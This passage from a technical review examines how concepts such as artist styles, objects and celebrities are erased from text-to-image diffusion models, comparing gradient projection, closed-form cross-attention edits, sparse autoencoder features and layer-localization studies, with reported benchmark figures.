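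The cross-attention layers help explain this. They compute keys and values by multiplying a word's embedding by a matrix $W$, so a change to $W$ that alters one word's key and value also alters those of words with similar embeddings. Lee and colleagues asked a language model for related concepts, kept those whose embeddings were close to the target's, and projected the unlearning gradient away from the span of these embeddings. Training along the projected gradient leaves the keys and values of the kept concepts unchanged, for the same reason that gradient projection memory preserves the outputs for old inputs.

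This method best preserved other styles after style removals and other objects after object removals. It preserved styles slightly less well than two alternatives after object removals, and merging separately edited models worked better in a test with celebrities on SDXL. Combining the projection with these other methods improved the results further.

Kothandaraman and Pytlarz do the reverse, projecting a learning gradient away from one forbidden direction. Their method could use a similar correction, but the choice of retained concepts would matter even more. If they removed from $g_{\text{feat}}$ everything it shares with the main prompt's gradient, $g_{\text{main}}$, the remainder would be perpendicular to $g_{\text{main}}$, and projecting it out would leave $g_{\text{main}}$ unchanged. The retained gradients would therefore have to come from other pictures, such as ordinary pandas and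 other cartoons.

Lee and colleagues also found that the change in the weights depends more on the replacement than on the target. When they mapped different targets to the same replacement, the weight changes were highly correlated. A direction in weight space that erases a style may therefore mostly represent whatever the model draws instead.

### When concepts overlap heavily

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, proved in 2026 that some damage is unavoidable with UCE, the cross-attention edit from the previous section. UCE balances erasing a target embedding $c$ against preserving a list of others, and both goals contribute to the same sum of squared errors. For a retained embedding $p$, the change relative to the target's change is

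$$\frac{\|\Delta W p\|}{\|\Delta W c\|} = \frac{|c^\top N^{-1}p|}{c^\top N^{-1}c}$$

where $N$ is built from the target and all the retained embeddings. The ratio measures how much $p$ overlaps with $c$ after adjusting for the rest of the list, so a concept with half the overlap suffers half the change.

Their own method requires $\Delta W p = 0$ for every retained embedding $p$ and erases the target as well as that constraint allows. Across ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, a classifier recognized the erased object in 0.8 percent of pictures, compared with 7.8 percent for UCE. Accuracy on the other objects fell by 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. The improvements were smaller for five artists. Preservation is imperfect in practice because a word's embedding at the edited layers also depends on its position and the words around it.

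An appendix to *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) shows that a single target $c$ can still reach its replacement exactly, unless it lies entirely within the protected subspace. By the method's formula, the size of the edit is inversely proportional to the length of the part of $c$ outside that subspace. If 98 percent of the target's squared length lies inside, the edit is about seven times as large as it would be with no overlap. A larger edit puts any concept missing from the protected list at greater risk.

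Concepts erased together can also interfere with one another. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* erases up to 100 celebrities at once by rotating the weight matrices. Mapping each person to a separate replacement left 7.59 percent of the pictures of erased people recognizable. Treating everyone to be erased as one subspace reduced this to 3.44 percent and raised the recognition rate for celebrities who were not erased from 91.37 to 94.42 percent.

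The subspaces in both papers contain several concepts, each with its own embedding, so neither paper shows that any one celebrity, object or artist needs several directions.

### More complete or more pure

Projecting out a larger subspace can never take less from a retained concept than projecting out a smaller subspace inside it. If $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are perpendicular directions of length one, the squared length taken from a retained vector $r$ is

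$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle r, u_i\rangle^2$$

and every extra direction adds a term that is zero or positive.

To see this in the earlier example, we can add a fourth number for another of Snoopy's features. One description of Snoopy is now $(4, 3, 0, 0)$, a second is $(4, 0, 0, 3)$, and Mickey is $(4, 0, 3, 0)$. Projecting out the first description leaves 59 percent of the second one's squared length and removes 41 percent of Mickey's. Projecting out both removes the second description completely, but it also removes 50 percent of Mickey's squared length. Correcting both directions first would leave Mickey unchanged, but 41 percent of each Snoopy description's squared length would remain because that part is shared with Mickey.

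Studies of a single style or character report few figures for this trade-off, but the celebrity experiment measured it for a growing list of people. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector recognized the right person. For the people to be kept, that share was 97.5 percent with the original model.

| People erased | Rotation: erased people recognized | Rotation: others recognized | UCE: erased people recognized | UCE: others recognized |
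|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 96.9% | 2.5% | 90.9% |
| 50 | 2.7% | 95.9% | 38.9% | 88.3% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 94.4% | 58.7% | 76.8% |

The side effects of erasing more people are small with the rotation and large with UCE, so the method matters at least as much as the number of directions.

A developer can also remove more by pushing harder along one direction. In RASteer, raising the strength from 1.5 to 4 reduced recognition of the erased character from 29.5 to 7.9 percent, and recognition of the other characters only from 99.3 to 98.1 percent. For styles, recognition of the erased artist fell from 38.2 to 1.7 percent, but recognition of the other artists fell from 99.0 to 93.3 percent. This larger drop for the other artists would make sense if painters have more in common with one another than cartoon characters do.

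Protecting more concepts also has a limit, which may be most serious for faces. Dravid and colleagues could reconstruct new people from the main patterns of variation among models fine-tuned on other people. In such a space, combinations of enough retained faces would reproduce most of any target's face, so a method that protected all of them exactly would have almost nothing left to remove.

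## Features and layers inside the network

The methods described so far start from a concept and compute a direction for it. Researchers can also start by learning a long list of directions that the network uses, and then check which ones respond to a concept such as Van Gogh's style. The number that respond depends heavily on how the researchers made the list, so it is not a reliable measure of how many directions a style needs.

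### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained sparse autoencoders on two cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for objects and one for styles. At each of 16 × 16 positions in the image, the block's output is a vector $x$ of 1,280 numbers. The encoder turns $x$ into 20,480 feature strengths, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as

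$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a fixed vector. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible and uses no labels, so nobody knows what a feature stands for until they look at what activates it. In these two blocks, the reconstruction missed 18 and 20 percent of the variance. When Cywiński and Deja edit a feature, they add the missing part back unchanged, so any of the style that lies there survives.

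Because only a few features can be active at once, training favors features that represent common combinations. Suppose Snoopy adds $(1, 0)$ to an activation and snow adds $(0, 1)$. A single "Snoopy in snow" feature pointing along $(1, 1)$ can reconstruct that scene, while separate features for Snoopy and snow would both have to be active. If the list contains all three, Snoopy appears in two features even though he has only one direction, and switching off the plain Snoopy feature doesn't remove him from a scene that uses the "Snoopy in snow" feature.

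*Feature splitting* means that one concept is spread over several features. It tends to increase when an autoencoder has more features available, which is probably why the one that Skierś and colleagues trained for "monster" used six times as many features when it had more to choose from.

### One feature for a style, about two for an object

Cywiński and Deja tested their features on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles, from "Van Gogh" and "Monet" to "Bricks" and "Rust". It comes with a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to draw them. To find the features for a concept $c$, they gave each feature a score at each noise level:

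$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg c})}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$, $D_c$ is a set of activations from pictures with the concept, and $D_{\neg c}$ is a set from pictures without it. A feature that accounts for 3 percent of all feature strength in Van Gogh pictures and 0.5 percent in other pictures scores 0.025. Dividing by the totals keeps features that are active everywhere from dominating.

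During generation, the researchers multiplied the strength of each top-scoring feature by a negative number wherever it was more active than its average. One feature at each noise level was enough to erase a style. A classifier failed to recognize the erased style in 96.8 percent of pictures generated from prompts for it, but still recognized other styles 98.7 percent of the time and objects 98.1 percent. Erasing an object took 1.9 features on average, and the classifier failed to recognize the erased object in 84.2 percent of pictures.

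Removing one feature per style worked very well on this benchmark, but the cutoff determined that only one would be removed. Cywiński and Deja removed features scoring above the 99.999th percentile, and with 20,480 features only the top one can qualify. They found that removing it was enough to pass the test, but they did not measure how much of the style lay in the other features. The top feature can also change with the noise level, so the method may use many different directions over the 100 steps of generating a picture.

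As with CASteer, the negative multiplier makes successful erasure weaker evidence that the direction is complete. The multiplier was −1 for styles but reached −30 for objects.

There is better evidence that the style features are sufficient to produce a style. When Cywiński and Deja gave the model an empty prompt and added a style's top features to the activations, the example pictures took on that style. The features were also most active on patches with the style's typical patterns. In the examples, however, they were active on the background but not on the object, which Cywiński and Deja count as precision. A painter's style usually covers the figures too, so the features may capture only part of it.

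Whether a style has its own feature also depends on the autoencoder's training data. Cywiński and Deja trained another autoencoder on pictures in only 25 of the 50 styles. Erasure worked in 99.8 percent of pictures for those styles but in only 51 percent for the other 25, although the image model was the same and could generate all 50.

### Gathering an object into one feature

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, argue that objects are harder to erase because ordinary training splits them over several features. They took an autoencoder trained in the usual way, found the top-scoring feature for each object, and continued training with an extra loss for that feature:

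$$-\log \sigma(v)$$

where $v$ is the feature's strength before the encoder discards the weaker ones, and $\sigma$ squeezes it to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the feature is strongly active, and it applies only to pictures whose prompt names the object. Two further terms keep the other features sparse and discourage object features from being active together with style features.

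For "flowers", the highest score rose from 0.017 to 0.040, and a single feature now stood out from the rest. At most noise levels, a simple classifier was about as accurate with only the top feature for each object as with all the features. Erasing objects also worked better, averaging 91.5 percent across three measures (how often the erased object disappears, and how often other objects and the styles remain recognizable), compared with 82.3 percent when Cassano and colleagues ran the SAeUron code.

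For styles, the extra training made almost no difference, with averages of 98.2 and 98.1 percent. Styles in this benchmark may not have been split much to begin with. They are also probably more uniform than a real painter's work, because the model learned them from one dataset of stylized pictures.

In a test with nudity, SAeUron used 205 features to reduce the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 743 to 18. The supervised autoencoder left 47 with one feature and 9 with two. Much of that improvement may come from the larger multiplier, which was −49 with one feature and −600 with two. It is therefore unclear whether nudity needs two directions, though the training prompts, "naked man" and "naked woman", make that plausible.

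A concept can take 205 features with one autoencoder and two with another, so the number of features depends as much on how the autoencoder was trained as on the image model. Gathering an object into one feature also doesn't prove that the image model represents it as a single direction. The extra loss rewards a feature for being active whenever flowers are present, but other features can still hold the shape of the petals or the color.

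### Features that several concepts share

Features can also combine concepts that a developer wants to keep apart. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that using SAeUron to remove "dogs in cartoon style" also damaged flowers in cartoon style. An autoencoder can reconstruct its input accurately without separating the object from the style.

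The SAEParate method adds a loss that compares whole patterns of feature strengths. The loss pulls together the patterns for pictures of the same concept and pushes apart those for different concepts, and a deeper encoder gives the method more freedom to do this. Afterwards, the features selected for different objects no longer overlapped at all. However, the reconstruction became somewhat less accurate. In a smaller experiment, the variance it missed rose from 17 to 22 percent.

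For pairs such as "dogs in cartoon style", the method erased the target in 94.1 percent of pictures, compared with 63.0 percent for SAeUron. The average across target, related and unrelated pictures rose from 56.9 to 94.5 percent. SAEmnesia, adapted to use a single feature for each pair, averaged 51.6 percent.

All three methods used the same block of the same image model to erase the 20 objects, yet they removed different numbers of features.

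| Method | Features removed per object | Erased object not recognized | Other objects recognized | Styles recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 1.9 on average | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SAEmnesia | 1 | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| SAEParate | 1 to 4 | 95.2% | 95.9% | 94.3% |

The most selective method generally removed more features than SAEmnesia did. It removed 2 to 13 features for the style-object pairs, even though each pair is a narrower concept than the style or the object alone.

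Kim and colleagues also varied the number of features and the strength of the intervention separately, which few studies do. Changing the strength from −1 to −11 increased the share of pictures without the target from 61.4 to 96.8 percent. At any given strength, loosening the cutoff to include roughly eleven features instead of roughly two slightly lowered that share, by up to 6 points. If a concept still appears after a few features are removed, too little strength may therefore be a more likely cause than too few features.

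The erasure was less secure against prompts designed to defeat it. With an optimized five-token prefix added to the prompt, the share of pictures in which the classifier did not find the erased object fell from 94.9 to 49.7 percent for SAEParate and from 83.7 to 34.2 percent for SAeUron. Some of this drop may be due to classifier errors. Cywiński and Deja point out that the classifier must name an object even when the picture contains none, so it sometimes names the erased one by chance. In their own test, the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the erased object's name barely changed after successful attacks.

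### Detecting an object and removing it

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues later examined how the negative multipliers affect pictures, including those from their own earlier method, in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026). At a typical strength, about 28 percent of the edited activation values lay outside the range of the diffusion model's normal activations, for both SAeUron and SAEmnesia. A model that can interpret images found visible artifacts, such as gray blobs, in 57 percent of SAeUron's pictures and 49.8 percent of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2 percent of pictures made without erasing. On a subset of 150 pictures, people saw artifacts in 90.7 percent of those from SAEmnesia, while the image-interpreting model had found them in 39.5 percent.

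These artifacts weaken the earlier results for objects. If a classifier does not recognize a horse in a ruined picture, the benchmark counts the horse as erased, so the high scores may partly reflect damage that has little to do with horses.

The researchers' alternative uses the features only to find the object. They mark every patch where one of the object's features is more active than its average, along with the neighboring patches. They replace the whole activation vector at each marked patch with one from a random unmarked patch in the same image. Artifacts fell to 16.3 percent with SAeUron's features and 15.5 percent with SAEmnesia's, and erasure was only slightly less effective.

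The features are thus good detectors, but the replacement discards all 1,280 numbers at a patch, so its success does not show that the object lay along the feature's direction. Even the detection seems to have been incomplete. When the researchers replaced only the marked patches, erasure with SAeUron's features worked in 49 percent of pictures, compared with 85 percent when they also replaced the neighboring patches. Enough of the object remained in those neighbors for the model to redraw it about half the time.

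The study covers objects. The replacement would be hard to apply to an artist's style, because a style usually fills the whole image and leaves no clean patches to copy from.

### A watercolor style in five parts

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces how earlier features produce a later one in FLUX.1 [schnell], rather than counting features in one block. FLUX.1 [schnell] is a transformer that generates a picture in four steps. Its early blocks process the image and the prompt in separate streams that exchange information through attention.

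Mazur and colleagues used transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input as a sum of a few features. A sparse autoencoder also uses a sum of a few features, but to rebuild the same vector it receives. If the attention pattern and a few other quantities stay fixed for a given picture, the input to a later feature is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, the transcoders' errors and the original input. Each earlier feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by a weight, so the researchers can see which features matter most.

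They found a feature for watercolor in the image stream and traced it back to five components:

- Three are in the image stream. They include one for clouds and steam and one for brightly colored things such as flags and colored pencils.
- Two are in the text stream. One responds to phrases such as "light haze" and "smoke", and the other to phrases such as "pastel-colored".

None of the features in the trace concerned the subject of the picture.

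Mazur and colleagues then changed all five together for the prompt "a cat, watercolor painting". Weakening them made the cat more realistic, and strengthening them produced looser washes and spills of color. The cat itself stayed the same. They present these pictures of one style as an illustration, and left the case out of their blind evaluation because style has no yes-or-no test of success.

The trace suggests that the number of directions can vary with depth. One block has a single watercolor feature, while a few blocks earlier the trace shows a pastel palette, a haze and several other parts. The count of five parts is not firm, because for image features in general, the earlier features in the simplified traces explained only 46 percent of the total, and much of the rest was error.

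Another experiment used the concept of a baseball bat. One set of five features responded to the words "baseball bat", and another set of five responded to related words such as "glove" and "batter". Three annotators labeled pictures without knowing which edit had produced them. Suppressing the first set replaced or removed the bat in 45.8 percent of pictures. Suppressing the second usually left a plain wooden stick, and suppressing both left a recognizable bat in only 2.1 percent. Some of the features that make the object a baseball bat therefore do not respond to its name, and a search based on the name would miss them. It is unclear how often suppressing the second set removes the bat's identity, because the annotators saw a bat-shaped object that had lost its identity in 87.5 percent of pictures, but a vision-language model detected one in only 37.5 percent.

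A color test compared suppressing one feature with suppressing four. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX often draws a red one. Across eight prompts of this kind, the unedited model produced the requested color 36.2 percent of the time. Suppressing the feature for red raised this to 56.2 percent, and also suppressing three other features from its trace raised it to 82.1 percent. When the three extra features were instead chosen only because they responded to the prompt's words, the rate was 64.2 percent, so the choice of extra features mattered as well as their number. The larger edit destroyed the object in 13.8 percent of pictures, while suppressing the single feature never did. One annotator labeled the pictures, also blind.

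The timing of an edit mattered even more. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two of the four steps removed the cat in 72.2 percent of pictures, while suppressing them in the last two steps never did. An edit to the text stream that changed the style to watercolor followed the same pattern in the one example shown. By the last step, the model relied almost entirely on the image. If training behaves similarly, a forbidden gradient computed at a low noise level would depend only weakly on the forbidden prompt and would mostly reflect general denoising of the picture.

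### Which blocks an artist's style needs

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied where in the network an artist's name has its effect. For each block, they measured how much the name's tokens add to the image through attention, averaged over many prompts and noise samples. They ranked the blocks by this measure, then generated the images again, giving the top $K$ blocks a neutral prompt without the artist's name and the other blocks the full prompt.

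A style counted as surviving if it scored above a fixed threshold on the style measure of Somepalli and colleagues. In PixArt-α, a transformer with 28 blocks, withholding the artist's name from the top four blocks was enough to push roughly 80 percent of the artists below the threshold. Picasso typically required six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh about twelve.

The degree of concentration also varied by model and type of concept. SANA, another transformer, concentrated most concepts in a few blocks. In FLUX, withholding information from the top blocks affected copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more than animals.

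These counts show where the name affects the picture, which is not quite the same as where the model stores the style. A block can also be necessary for every style without storing any particular one. When Cywiński and Deja disabled one block of their U-Net, almost all style disappeared from the example pictures. However, Voynov and colleagues had found that every cross-attention layer they tested contributed to style. Both findings can be true if the other layers' contributions have to pass through that block.

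### Many layers, one gradient

A style that involves twelve blocks could still correspond to one direction in weight space. Suppose learning a character changes one weight in an early block and one in a late block, and the gradient for its description is $(2, 1)$. Projecting out that gradient limits learning in both blocks. A problem arises only if the gradient for another description of the character has a different ratio between the blocks. If that gradient is $(1, 2)$, its cosine with the first is 0.8, and the projection leaves 36 percent of its squared length.

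Kothandaraman and Pytlarz's method therefore depends less on how many blocks a style uses than on whether it uses them in the same proportions from one picture or description to the next. Zarei and colleagues averaged over prompts, so their results do not show whether the proportions stay the same. Comparing the block scores for individual prompts would be a quick first test.

*Finding Dori* (2025) gives some reason to expect the proportions to vary. It studies training pictures that a model has memorized. Earlier defenses tried to stop the model from reproducing these pictures by pruning the weights that seemed responsible, but small changes to the prompt embedding could still bring a picture back. Different embeddings that produced the same picture led to different activations inside the model, and different pruning methods selected different weights for it. This is only indirect evidence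 about artists, because a copy of one picture is much narrower than a style.

The spread of a name's effect across blocks is a more immediate problem for a direction defined in the activations of a single block. If a name has its effect in a dozen blocks, removing a Van Gogh direction after the third still lets later blocks add the style again. Removing it after the last would catch more, because each block adds its output to a running total, but the concept may be harder to separate by then. Mazur and colleagues found features for reflections in two neighboring blocks of FLUX. When suppressing the earlier feature removed or weakened a reflection, the water or mirror stayed intact 86 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the later feature. This may be partly why CARE, CASteer and the adapter from Lyu and colleagues all use a separate direction for each layer.
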